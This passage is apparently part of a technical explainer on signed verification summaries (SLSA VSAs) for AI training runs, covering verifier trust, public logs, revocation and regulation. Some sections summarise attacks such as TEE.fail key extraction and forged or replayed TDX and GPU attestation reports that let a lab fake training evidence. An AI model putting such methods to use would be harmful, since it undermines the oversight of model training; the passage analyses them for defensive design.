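| Also contains `SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_3` and a field the software does not recognize | Pass | Accept, if the customer's list allows this verifier to assess Build levels | `verifiedLevels` may contain other values, and SLSA requires consumers to ignore unknown fields |
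| Signed with the licensing auditor's key | Fail check 4 | Reject | The customer trusts the key, but not for this verifier's name |
| Contains only `SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_UNEVALUATED` | Fail check 7 | Reject | The verifier passed the checkpoint but did not make the training claim |
| Has no `timeVerified` and no policy digest | Pass | Reject under the added checks | The customer cannot tell how old the appraisal is or which version of the rules the verifier applied |

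## What trust moves to the verifier and how to limit it

The customer's checks depend on the verifier signing VSAs only for checkpoints that deserve to pass. An employee with access to the signing key could sign a VSA for a checkpoint that nobody had appraised. If the employee filled in every field correctly, the customer's software would accept it. SLSA warns that a VSA "does not protect against compromise of the verifier", and advises customers to consider carefully which verifiers they trust.

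Research on attested training tends to assume that the verifier is trustworthy. Spoczynski and colleagues designed Atlas to catch dishonest model producers, computing services and model hubs, but they trust the verifier to evaluate the evidence properly and publish a record of its evaluations. The customer in the invented run cannot confirm from the VSA alone that its verifier does both.

### Trust with and without the summary

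The table compares what would have to be true if the lab had given the customer all its evidence, including the training code, with what has to be true when the customer receives only a VSA.

| What has to hold | With the raw evidence | With only the VSA |
|---|---|---|
| The chip makers' keys, hardware and reference values are sound | Yes | Yes |
| The measured training program records truthfully what it reads and writes | Yes, but the customer can read the code | Yes, and the verifier must have read the code well |
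| Somebody competent appraises the evidence | The customer's own staff | The verifier's staff |
| The verifier reports its verdict honestly | Not needed | Yes |
| The verifier keeps its signing key safe | Not needed | Yes |
| The rules are strict enough | The customer writes them | The verifier writes them, though the customer may be able to read them |
| The lab's secrets stay secret | The lab must trust every customer | The lab must trust the verifier |

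Duddu and colleagues name two roots of trust for attested training, the chip maker's keys and outside certifiers, which are at the top of this table. A customer with a VSA still depends on both, and also on the verifier.

Confidentiality is mainly the lab's concern, but it affects the customer indirectly. A lab that fears leaks will prefer a verifier it knows well, and that close relationship gives the customer a reason to be wary of the verifier.

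Even so, the VSA may lower the customer's overall risk. A company with no firmware specialists would probably make more mistakes with 576 hardware reports than an experienced verifier would. Similarly, SLSA recommends concentrating trust in a few platforms because vetting a platform is slow manual work, while checking many artifacts from a vetted one is easy to automate. But one bad verifier can mislead every customer at once.

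### Who could act as the verifier

Spoczynski and colleagues expect model users, vendors or regulators to act as verifiers. The invented run has at least five plausible candidates.

| Candidate | Access to the evidence | Skill | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab itself | Complete | Knows the run better than anyone | Judges its own work |
| A cloud provider, if the lab rents its cluster | Runs the host machines, but needs the lab's permission to see training records | Strong on attestation and clusters | Sells to the lab, and may invest in it or compete with it |
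| The chip maker | Already appraises the hardware reports, but needs the lab's permission for the rest | Strongest on firmware and known flaws | Sells GPUs to the lab and would have to rule on faults in its own products |
| A paid auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Has to hire specialists in both firmware and training code | Wants the lab to renew the contract |
| A public body | Depends on its legal powers | May struggle to recruit specialists | Takes no fee from the lab, but may face political pressure to favor or obstruct it |

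A VSA from the lab itself could still help a customer who trusts the lab and worries only about tampering with the files after release, but it would be nearly useless to a regulator who doubts the lab's honesty.

Using the chip maker as the verifier would add the fewest new parties to trust, because the customer has to trust it anyway. But one dishonest or compromised company could then fake both the hardware reports and the verdict on them. A cloud provider has a related weakness, because it has physical access to the machines and would be vouching for evidence it was well placed to tamper with.

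That leaves the auditor and the public body. An auditor can probably start sooner, but its independence depends heavily on how the lab hires it. If the lab chooses the auditor and can replace it after an unfavorable result, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. It would be better for the regulator or a group of customers to choose the auditor, and for the lab to pay a fixed fee whatever the verdict. A public body avoids the fee but needs staff who can read a training program closely. Without them, it would have to take the lab's word for what the program does.

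### How trust in DigiNotar failed

Delegated trust has failed before on the web. When a browser connects to a secure website, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to that site. A certificate authority checks who controls the site and signs the certificate. Much like the lab's customer, the browser never sees the evidence.

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority. According to *Black Tulip* (2012), the security company Fox-IT's investigation report, an intruder entered its network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about. By the end of July, it believed it had contained the problem.

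DigiNotar had missed at least one certificate, which covered Google's websites. Somebody posted it publicly on 28 August, 40 days after DigiNotar detected the intrusion. By then attackers had used the certificate for weeks to intercept traffic from roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, criticizes DigiNotar for not promptly telling its customers or the government.

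Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not confirm that the list was complete. DigiNotar generally kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder had taken over, and Fox-IT found evidence of tampering, so the absence of suspicious entries did not rule out other false certificates. Browser makers could not block only the bad certificates, so they had to stop trusting DigiNotar altogether. This also hurt websites with genuine certificates, and DigiNotar went bankrupt.

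The same could happen to a training verifier. If it had no reliable record of what its key had signed, customers would have to discard all its VSAs after a break-in, including a genuine one for checkpoint D. The verifier should therefore keep its issuance records on a system that the signing service cannot alter.

DigiNotar's breach also shows the limits of protecting a key with hardware. The company kept its keys in a hardware security module, which signs with a key but does not release it. The intruder still got signatures by controlling servers that could use the module while a key was active. Fox-IT found signs that some servers automatically signed lists of revoked certificates, which required an active key. A verifier of large training runs might issue only a few VSAs a month, so it could keep its key inactive between them and require two employees to activate it.

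Audits did not prevent the failure either. PricewaterhouseCoopers certified that DigiNotar's management system for issuing certificates met European standards, and ENISA notes that an independent auditor examined the company every year. But ENISA also reports that Fox-IT found weak administrator passwords, insufficient logging and no antivirus protection. The lab's customer should treat an audit of the verifier as useful, but not as proof that the verifier's key is safe.

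### The repair and its limits

Certificate Transparency's *Our Story* describes the project as a response to the DigiNotar attack and similar ones. Certificate authorities now submit certificates to public, append-only logs, and major browsers reject certificates without proof of logging. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

The repair was slow. Google launched the first log in March 2013, and Chrome began requiring logging for certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Apple followed that October. Firefox joined them in February 2025, more than 13 years after the attack on DigiNotar (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*).

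The logs showed that Symantec, a large American authority, had wrongly issued thousands of certificates, and that the Chinese authority WoSign had backdated some of its own. Browser makers eventually stopped trusting both. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* notes that the logs also let outsiders check whether an authority follows its declared practices.

However, a log helps only if somebody reads it. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service without permission. Fina said they were internal tests. The certificates appeared in public logs, and the first dated from February 2024, but Cloudflare did not act until outsiders reported them in September 2025. Cloudflare sells alerts based on these logs,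 but its own system did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, and its staff could not keep up with the number of certificates to review.

### Logging VSAs in public

A public log of VSAs could work in a similar way. The verifier would submit each VSA before the lab released it, and the log would return a signed receipt. The customer would reject any VSA that lacked receipts from two logs with different operators. SLSA does not require any of this.

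This would be a good defense against a stolen signing key. The thief would have to either submit the false VSA to a log, where the verifier could see it, or send it without a receipt to customers, who would reject it. The verifier should automatically compare the log with its own records, which would be much easier than Cloudflare's task because the verifier issues so few VSAs. A log would also make backdating difficult, since a VSA dated October that first appeared in the log in December would look suspicious.

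Logging would be a much weaker defense against the verifier itself. A website's owner knows which certificates it requested and has good reason to report any others, but nobody is in that position for a training VSA. If the verifier passed checkpoint D without checking all the nodes, the log entry would look the same as one for a careful appraisal. Only the verifier and the lab have the evidence that would reveal the error, and the lab benefits from the pass.

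Log operators can also fail. Izenpe, a Spanish authority that ran a certificate log, accidentally produced a split view, in which different readers could see different versions of the log. Using two logs reduces this risk, but somebody still has to compare the versions that different readers receive.

The lab might object that a public log would reveal how many models it trains and when. The log entry could instead contain only the verifier's name and a digest of the signed VSA. The verifier could still spot any entry it had not made, and the customer could check the digest against the VSA it received.

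### Adding a second verifier

The customer could require VSAs from two verifiers. If each wrongly passes 1% of the checkpoints that should fail, and their errors are independent, both will pass only 0.01% of those checkpoints (1% × 1%).

But the two verifiers' errors are not fully independent, because both examine reports from the same hardware. Suppose the hardware's security fails 0.5% of the time, for example because someone has extracted a key from a chip, and that each failure fools every verifier. The joint error rate is then 0.5% + (99.5% × 0.01%), or about 0.51%. All these rates are illustrative.

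| Verifiers that must all pass the checkpoint | Chance of a false pass if errors are independent | Chance with the shared hardware root |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | About 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.01% | About 0.51% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | About 0.50% |

In this example, the second verifier removes about two thirds of the risk, while a third verifier removes almost no more. Further improvement would have to come from better hardware or a different kind of evidence.

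Using different hardware attestation services would not solve the problem. Intel's service relies on NVIDIA to appraise the GPUs, although Intel describes its service and NVIDIA's as "two independent verifiers". If two outside verifiers each used a different one of these services, both would still depend on NVIDIA's reference values. They might also use the same appraisal software and so share its bugs.

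A second verifier would be more useful if it checked different evidence from the first. For example, it could take a checkpoint from the middle of a segment, repeat a few hours of training on its own machines, and compare the results with the lab's. This check would not depend on the lab's GPUs signing truthful reports. The lab would have to save more checkpoints and share some of its data, and the verifier would need to allow for small numerical differences between machines.

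The customer must also require both VSAs. If it accepts a VSA from either verifier, a lab refused by one can try the other, and the chance of a false pass rises to about 2% before counting the hardware. The web had an extreme version of this problem in 2011. ENISA notes that browsers accepted a certificate for any site from any of about 600 authorities, so each authority was a single point of failure for every site.

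A second verifier adds protection, but the lab must pay another fee and show its secrets to another outsider. Using two verifiers may be reasonable for a model that a hospital will use, but excessive for one that writes marketing copy.

### Inspecting the evidence later

An inspector can later use the digests in `inputAttestations` to repeat an appraisal of the same records. Random inspections can show whether a verifier is careless or dishonest across many VSAs.

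Suppose 5% of a verifier's passes are false, meaning that the evidence broke a rule. If an inspector examines 45 randomly chosen passing VSAs, the chance that all of them are sound is 0.95^45, or about 10%. The inspector has about a 90% chance of finding at least one false pass.

Rarer false passes are harder to catch. If 1% of passes are false, 45 inspections have a 36% chance of finding one, and the inspector would need about 230 for a 90% chance. The calculation assumes that the inspector recognizes every false pass it examines. If it recognizes only half of them, the 90% chance in the original example falls to about 68%.

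A verifier of large training runs might issue fewer than 45 VSAs a year, in which case the inspector should examine them all. For a busier verifier, the inspector should draw the sample from a complete public log after the verifier has issued the VSAs. If the verifier supplied the list, it could leave off VSAs it did not want examined.

Sampling works much less well inside a single run. If one of the 64 hardware results behind checkpoint D were bad, an inspector who checked ten would have only a 16% chance of finding it. Since one altered node can influence all the weights, the inspector should check all 64, which software can do quickly.

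Inspections deter careless work, but they come after customers have started to use the model. They also work only if somebody keeps the records and the lab lets the inspector see them. A hardware report that the lab forged well enough to fool the verifier would probably fool the inspector too.

### Running the appraisal in attested hardware

The verifier can also give the customer evidence of its own behavior by publishing its appraisal program and running it in a confidential virtual machine:

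1. Anyone can read the published code, build the program and compute its expected measurement.
2. The program creates the key that will sign VSAs, and a hardware quote ties that key to the measurement, as with the lab's training program.
3. The lab encrypts its evidence so that only this program can read it. The program applies the policy and signs a VSA if the checkpoint passes.

The customer checks the quote once and then treats the key like any other verifier's key. This construction follows SLSA's principle of trusting code over individuals, although it is not part of SLSA.

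Running the verifier in a trusted execution environment would stop an employee from signing a VSA without an appraisal, and make it much harder to copy the key or read the lab's secrets. The verifier could run on the lab's own premises, so the evidence would never leave the lab, because the customer would be relying on the measured program and not on whoever owned the machine. But the lab could submit different selections of evidence until one passed, so the program should publicly log every attempt. It should also refuse to sign without fresh data on revoked firmware, in case the lab blocked its network connection.

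This design cannot automate the whole appraisal, because somebody still has to approve the training image under rule 2. If that person approved an image that falsifies records, the appraisal program would apply the rules correctly to false records. Publishing the name of each image's approver would at least make somebody accountable.

The design also makes the customer more dependent on hardware. If the lab and the verifier both used Intel's TDX, a single flaw in TDX might let an attacker forge the training evidence and the VSA. The verifier could reduce this overlap by running its program on AMD's hardware.

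### Zero-knowledge proofs about training

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs. Ideally, the lab would prove that checkpoint D came from running a declared training method on data it had committed to in advance. Anyone could check the proof, so the customer would not need to trust a verifier or a chip maker for that part of the claim.

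The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to prove training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than inference because it is long, often random, and carries its state from one step to the next. Duddu and colleagues cite a proof for logistic regression, a very simple type of model, trained on about 262,000 records. Training the model and generating the proof took 72 seconds per pass through the data.

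Later systems have handled neural networks, but only small ones. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes proofs of training as feasible for "useful, albeit limited, models". Its examples include zkDL, which can prove one training update of a network with 10 million parameters in under a second.

The largest model with a reported proof in papers from 2025 and 2026 appears to have 13 billion parameters. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that generating a proof for a model of that size takes 131 seconds and checking one takes less than half a second. These figures cover the main operations in running a finished model on a text of 512 tokens (short pieces of text), but not training.

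In this method, the lab commits to its weights before an auditor chooses the test texts, so it cannot tune the model to them. The lab then proves how well the committed model scored on those texts. The proof does not show where the weights came from, so a model copied from a competitor could pass just as easily. It also uses a copy of the weights rounded to integers, which somebody would still have to connect to the files in the release manifest.

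Some trust in the auditor also remains. Liang and colleagues assume that the auditor follows the procedure and reports the result correctly. A customer would also have to trust the auditor not to show the lab the test texts in advance.

Liang and colleagues call proofs of training itself "prohibitively expensive" at the scale of modern language models. They cite an earlier system, Kaizen, which needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. If the invented run took 100,000 steps, proving them one after another at that speed would take almost three years, and each step of a large language model would take far longer.

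Fine-tuning is a more realistic use. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by proving changes to only a small set of the model's weights. In its tests, a training step on 2,048 tokens took about 17 seconds to prove with the smaller of two settings. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours on one machine. Checking the final proof took less than 0.2 seconds.

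The lab could therefore use a VSA for the 30-day run and a proof for a short round of fine-tuning afterwards. The customer would rely on the verifier for checkpoint D but could check the later changes itself. The proof would show that those changes came from the data the lab had committed to, but, like rule 4, it would not detect mislabeled data.

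## Withdrawing a summary when its evidence is discredited

The VSA for checkpoint D records what the verifier concluded on 5 October 2026. If people later learn something about the hardware, the policy or the verifier that would have changed the verdict, the VSA's signature will still validate and its `verificationResult` will still be `PASSED`.

Version 1.2 of SLSA's VSA format has no standard field for an expiry date or a revocation, so an outdated VSA still passes all seven mandatory checks. The lab's customer does not hold the evidence, so it cannot look up the firmware versions again and reach a new verdict. It depends on somebody else to notice the problem, repeat the appraisal and announce the result.

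### Four triggers

| Trigger | What is in doubt | Would a new appraisal settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty policy | Whether the rules were strict enough | Yes, if somebody kept the evidence |
| Compromised verifier key | Whether the verifier issued the VSA | The verifier only has to check its issuance records |
| Revoked firmware | Whether the nodes behaved as their reports imply | Partly, because it would identify the affected nodes but not whether anyone exploited the flaw |
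| Extracted hardware key | Whether genuine hardware signed the reports | No, because a forged report can look the same as a real one |

A faulty policy is the easiest problem to repair. Suppose the verifier finds that its policy never required GPU debugging to be off. NVIDIA's tokens include a claim about debugging status, so the verifier can check the archived tokens against a corrected policy and issue a replacement VSA with a `V2` value.

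If somebody steals the verifier's signing key, customers have to stop accepting that key, which means they also reject the genuine VSA for checkpoint D. They cannot make an exception for VSAs dated before the theft, because the thief can write any date in `timeVerified`. Receipts from public logs would help distinguish old VSAs from backdated ones. The theft does not affect the evidence, so the verifier can sign its genuine VSAs again with a new key.

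Revoked firmware takes more work to recover from. In *Attestable Audit*, Imamura (2026) proposes that a protected environment audit a program once and issue a certificate that customers can reuse. If the chip maker revokes the firmware behind a certificate, the certificate fails verification and somebody must rerun the audit on a repaired machine. That is tolerable for a short software audit, but the equivalent for checkpoint D would be repeating part of a 30-day training run.

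An extracted hardware key is the worst case, because it undermines the evidence that the verifier would use to reach a new verdict.

### What TEE.fail showed

TEE.fail is a physical attack on server processors that became public in October 2025. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *Poster*, a conference summary of the research, that they extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with the fully trusted status "UpToDate". They could then sign false TDX reports for software that had no hardware protection. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for a comparable setup.

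Chuang and colleagues also defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation by presenting a genuine attestation from a different computer as their own, which passed the check while their workloads ran unprotected. They do not report extracting a key from a GPU. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine, but they do not report obtaining AMD's own attestation key.

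These results matter for the invented run because the verifier relies on a CPU quote to know that the approved training program ran. A lab with an extracted Intel key could sign quotes for a program it never ran and attach GPU reports from other machines, and all six rules would appear to hold. The verifier could require 16 different CPU identities in each segment, but a lab that had extracted one key could probably extract more with the same equipment.

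The chip makers do not plan to fix this. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research applies to 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors, which probably include those in the lab's nodes. It still considers such attacks out of scope. AMD rules out mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the memory encryption in current processors.

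A verifier that waits for a revocation notice may therefore never receive one. Intel did not plan to issue CVEs, the public identifiers security teams use to track flaws, for two earlier attacks of the same kind. The verifier has to follow the research itself and decide which hardware it still accepts.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) describes an attack that uses only software and needs no physical access. It extracts the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, derive their attestation keys. Anyone who has a chip's secret can forge reports from that chip for any firmware version, including versions that fix the flaw.

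AMD and the researchers disagree about how much this matters. According to AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, the first step of the attack exploits known flaws that EPYC firmware has blocked since a 2021 release. AMD told Shen and Qin that the rest of the attack needed no action because it depended on that step. This answer is reasonable if an honest operator keeps its machines up to date, but much weaker if the operator is the suspect, because Shen and Qin assume an attacker who can reinstall older firmware. Requiring a minimum firmware version in the policy would not help, since the forged report could show any version. The lab's nodes use Intel processors, but a verifier that runs its own appraisal program on AMD hardware should avoid Milan.

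### When the operator is the suspect

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, point out that a cloud company usually has two roles. The customer does not have to trust it as the operator of the host software, but does have to trust it not to physically attack the running hardware. This trust is often reasonable, since a large cloud provider has little to gain from attacking one customer's server and a lot to lose if caught.

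In the invented run, the lab owns the cluster. It has physical access to the machines, could keep that access for months, and might gain a great deal from a false VSA. The same applies to a contractor that houses the machines and depends on the lab for business. A regulator who doubts the lab's honesty cannot assume that the lab did not tamper with its hardware.

The specifications and research that the verifier might build on mostly don't address this problem. SLSA's draft Build Environment track excludes physical attacks on trusted execution hardware, and *PAL\*M* excludes attacks on the memory bus and the physical swapping of GPUs, so a training run could fully satisfy either design and still be vulnerable to TEE.fail.

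The most practical defense is to keep the lab away from the hardware. Imamura recommends that a third party with no incentive to cheat host the machines, and suggests cloud providers that meet this condition. A provider that has invested in the lab might not meet it. Chuang and colleagues describe two other responses that some blockchain services are already adopting: verifying that a machine is in a secure location, and accepting only listed processors known to be in one. Intel suggests that platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold for those machines.

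None of the six rules covers who holds the machines. This was already a fault in the policy when the verifier issued its VSA, because TEE.fail had been public for almost a year. A seventh rule could require a neutral host to record the identity of every CPU and GPU at installation and to supervise any physical access until training ends. The host should also receive the machines directly from the manufacturer or supplier, since the lab could otherwise extract a key before handing them over. Adding this rule would require a new policy and a `V2` value. Checkpoint D could not meet the new rule, because its training run has already finished and can no longer be supervised.

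### From discovery to notice

SLSA does not define a procedure for withdrawing a VSA. The verifier in the invented run could use this one:

1. **Retain the evidence.** The verifier keeps the original signed hardware reports as well as the attestation results, because a result reflects the reference values that applied on the day. It also keeps the certificates, nonces, segment records, provenance, policy, and revocation data it used. The lab should not hold the only copy, since it would benefit if an incriminating record disappeared. If the lab objects to the verifier keeping its logs, a third party could store an encrypted copy under terms that say who may open it. The retention period should last as long as anyone uses the model, plus some time for disputes.

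2. **Index every VSA.** The verifier records the CPU and GPU identities, processor models, firmware and driver versions, approved image, policy version, and signing key behind each VSA. When one of these becomes suspect, a search finds the affected VSAs without anyone having to reopen hundreds of reports.

3. **Repeat the appraisal.** The verifier applies the policy to the archived evidence using current revocation data. Sometimes the evidence cannot settle whether a node was affected. A VSA can only be `PASSED` or `FAILED`, so the policy should state in advance that an unresolved case fails.

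4. **Publish the result.** If the checkpoint still passes, the verifier issues a replacement with a new date. If it fails, the verifier issues a VSA for the same release manifest with `FAILED` in both `verificationResult` and `verifiedLevels`.

5. **Notify the relying parties.** The lab distributes the VSA, so the verifier may not know who has it. The contract should require the lab to forward notices within a few days, or customers should subscribe to them directly. Direct subscription is safer because the lab has a reason to delay bad news.

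The verifier's index needs to record more than firmware version numbers. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists a December 2025 fix for EPYC 7003 processors that left the boot loader's version number unchanged, along with a separate "Platform Info Bit". A verifier that had indexed only the boot loader's version could not have distinguished repaired machines from vulnerable ones.

Old evidence may also lack the necessary information. Researchers found a flaw that let an attacker with administrator access load malicious microcode on AMD processors. AMD released new microcode to fix it, but some machines also needed a firmware update to support attestation of the fix. A report from before that update might not show whether the machine was protected.

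Publishing a `FAILED` VSA does not cancel the earlier one. Both have valid signatures, and SLSA has no rule about which takes precedence. A dishonest lab could keep sending customers the October VSA. The verifier should therefore publish its latest verdict at an address it controls, and customers should look there before accepting a copy from the lab.

### Making an old VSA stop working

A verifier has three main ways to make customers stop relying on an old VSA. With short validity, each VSA lasts for perhaps two weeks and the verifier keeps renewing it. With a status list, the verifier publishes the current standing of each VSA. With scheduled reissue, the verifier repeats its appraisal at longer intervals and signs a new VSA each time.

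| Option | What version 1.2 already provides | What needs an extension or a contract | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short validity | `timeVerified`, and permission for customers to check it | The time limit and the duty to renew; an expiry date inside the VSA needs an extension | An outage at the verifier can disable good VSAs |
| Status list | Nothing specific | The list's format, address and signing key, and what to do when it is unavailable | Customers must contact the verifier regularly |
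| Scheduled reissue | All the fields of the new VSA | The schedule, the fee and the customer's duty to fetch the latest VSA | A bad VSA can last until the next scheduled appraisal |

If an expiry date were added to the VSA as an extension field, customers' software that did not recognize the field would have to ignore it, and so would accept an expired VSA. SLSA's guidance for provenance recommends against extensions like this, where ignoring a field turns a rejection into an acceptance.

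The verifier could instead put the period in the custom value, for example `EXAMPLE_ATTESTED_TRAINING_V1_2026Q4`. From January, customers would require the value ending in `2027Q1`, so the old VSA would fail the seventh mandatory check. This scheme is invented, but it needs no new field, and existing software that accepts custom values could enforce it. Customers would have to update the expected value every quarter.

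A status list can take effect much faster. It should list the digests of valid VSAs instead of only the withdrawn ones, because a verifier whose key was stolen may not know which false VSAs exist, a problem DigiNotar had with its false certificates. A list of valid VSAs would omit the false ones even if the verifier didn't know about them. The verifier should sign the list with a separate key and date it, so that a thief cannot add entries and nobody can pass off an old list as current. If the customer cannot reach the list, it should stop accepting the VSA after a short grace period. Otherwise an attacker could keep a withdrawn VSA in use by blocking the connection.

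Technical controls could go further and stop a model from running. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a developer preview from the company OPAQUE. It keeps a model's weights encrypted until the customer's machine passes attestation, and the model's builder can withdraw access later. A similar system could withhold the decryption key for a model whose VSA the verifier had withdrawn. However, the builder controls access in OPAQUE's design, so the lab would have to let the verifier switch off its product. A valid signature also would not show whether the signing key was still inside the hardware.

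### Firmware revoked 90 days after issue

Suppose all the GPUs ran the same firmware version in segment 2, and the lab updated the firmware before segment 3. On 3 January 2027, 90 days after the verifier issued the VSA, NVIDIA revokes the version used in segment 2. The verifier finds checkpoint D in its index the same day and completes a new appraisal on 8 January.

The checkpoint now fails rule 3, which forbids revoked firmware. The October VSA was correct when the verifier signed it, and nobody knows whether anyone exploited the flaw.

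Each row below shows what the customer sees if it relies on one option alone and hears nothing from the lab.

| Option | What the customer sees |
|---|---|
| Only the seven mandatory checks | The October VSA passes indefinitely |
| A 90-day age limit with no renewal | The October VSA passes until 3 January and then becomes too old, as it would have done if the firmware had been sound |
| Two-week validity | The latest renewal, from 28 December, passes until 11 January; no new one arrives, and the customer does not learn why |
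| A status list, checked daily | The VSA appears as "under review" by 4 January and is gone from the list of valid VSAs by 9 January |
| Reissue every 60 days, with a 90-day age limit | The VSA from 4 December passes until a `FAILED` VSA arrives on 2 February; if the customer never fetches the new one, the old one passes until 4 March |

The status list gives the earliest warning and is probably the best choice, with scheduled reissue as a fallback if the list stops working. None of these options helps a customer who checked the VSA once in October and never again, so the customer's software has to repeat the check for as long as the model is in use.

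To get a passing VSA under the same rules, the lab would have to retrain from checkpoint A, the last one saved before the revoked firmware came into use. Repeating segments 2, 3 and 4 would take 22.5 days and 69,120 GPU-hours. Imamura notes that if a program's build is reproducible, rebuilding it yields the same file, so only the certificate has to change. But large training runs often do not reproduce exactly, so the lab would probably get different weights, and the customer would have to replace its model.

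Rule 3 makes no exception for flaws that could have leaked data but not changed the weights. The lab might argue that its flaw was of this kind and that all this is therefore unnecessary. The verifier could add an exception in a new version of the policy and publish its reasons, and each customer could then decide whether to accept the new value.

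## What a regulator could accept a summary for

A customer who is unhappy with a VSA can reject it and buy another model. Some regulators can order the lab to hand over its evidence, so they don't have to rely on a VSA they doubt. Others learn only what an outside auditor reports, and would depend on a VSA about as much as the customer does.

The European Commission is in a stronger position than Illinois or California. None of the provisions described below mentions signed technical attestations such as VSAs. A regulator could still read a VSA that a lab sent in, but the provisions don't require it to give the VSA any weight, and a lab should not treat the omission as acceptance.

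### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations and it can generate language, images or video. The Commission notes that its AI Office, which supervises these models, can ask to see the documentation. Companies that build on the model also receive documentation, but they have no general right to the evidence behind it.

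The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. *Article 91* lets it request the documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider has complied. That probably covers the hardware results and segment records behind checkpoint D, if the Commission could explain why it needed them. A provider risks a fine for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so the lab would be taking that risk if it answered a request with a VSA it knew to be wrong, even though somebody else had signed it.

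If the information is not enough, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The office can also do so to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the Act associates with the most advanced models. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds that access may extend to the weights, the machines that host the model, and anything the provider's employees can reach. The list does not name training logs or reports from a training cluster, so the Commission would probably use Article 91 to request those.

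*Article 78* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect the lab's trade secrets and source code. Independent experts must commit to confidentiality, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before it appoints them.

One of the detailed rules requires anyone who sends the Commission a document by digital means to sign it with a qualified electronic signature, a type of digital signature that EU law regulates. This signature identifies the sender but does not show whether a verifier's finding inside the document is credible, so the rule does not amount to recognition of VSAs. The verifier's signature on a VSA would not automatically qualify, but the lab could attach the VSA to a letter that it signed in the required way.

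### Illinois and California

Illinois and California rely more on private auditors. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and *SB 813* (2026) reproduce the text of two California laws from September 2026. In the table, IVO stands for independent verification organization, California's term for an auditor the state has designated as expert in assessing AI risks.

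| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law sets up | Annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | A register of AI auditors, compulsory from 2029 for audits of controls needed to comply with state law | A voluntary scheme for designating IVOs, with criteria due by January 2028 |
| Who may see the evidence | The auditor, who gets unredacted material | The auditor, as far as the lab allows | The IVO, on terms it agrees with the lab |
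| What the state receives | A redacted copy of the audit report | Details of the auditor and its methods, and more if it investigates the auditor | The IVO's annual report on its methods |
| Protection for secrets | The lab may redact the report, limit note-taking and copying, and require confidentiality | Auditors may redact trade secrets from their published procedures, but the law imposes no general duty to keep a lab's information confidential | The IVO may redact its annual report, but must keep the original for five years |

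The Illinois law would not apply to the invented run. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would take the lab's 128 GPUs about 11 years at peak 16-bit speed. Its audit requirement applies only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The audits check whether a developer follows its own safety framework and publishes the required reports, not where a set of weights came from.

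The law is still a useful example of a regulator that has to work through an auditor. The law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds that the law doesn't explicitly entitle any state body to see an unredacted audit report. Even if the state asks for the report, the developer may redact it. But the law also exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" the state from public-records requests, so its drafters apparently expected the state to obtain some. A developer might hand one over voluntarily, or a court might order it to.

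Illinois requires large developers to publish some summaries of catastrophic risk assessments in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The law does not require anyone to sign these summaries cryptographically or link them to hardware evidence.

Commitments like those in `inputAttestations` could help an Illinois auditor. If the developer let the auditor read records only on its premises and barred copying, the auditor could still ask to take away the records' digests. An investigator who later obtained the records could then check whether they were the ones the auditor had read. The auditor would need the developer's consent to take the digests, because the law also lets the developer restrict note-taking.

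In California, a VSA could not replace the report that AB 1405 requires. The auditor must describe the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that nobody assessed and any important gaps in the evidence. A VSA has no standard field for these limitations, and its `PASSED` result could hide the gaps a regulator would want to know about. The law also requires a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law's rules, but does not address whether a signature on a VSA would meet this requirement.

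An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from disclosing confidential information in most circumstances. The enacted text has no such general ban, although accountants who use its special provisions must follow their own professional standards. The lab would therefore need to require confidentiality in its contract with the verifier.

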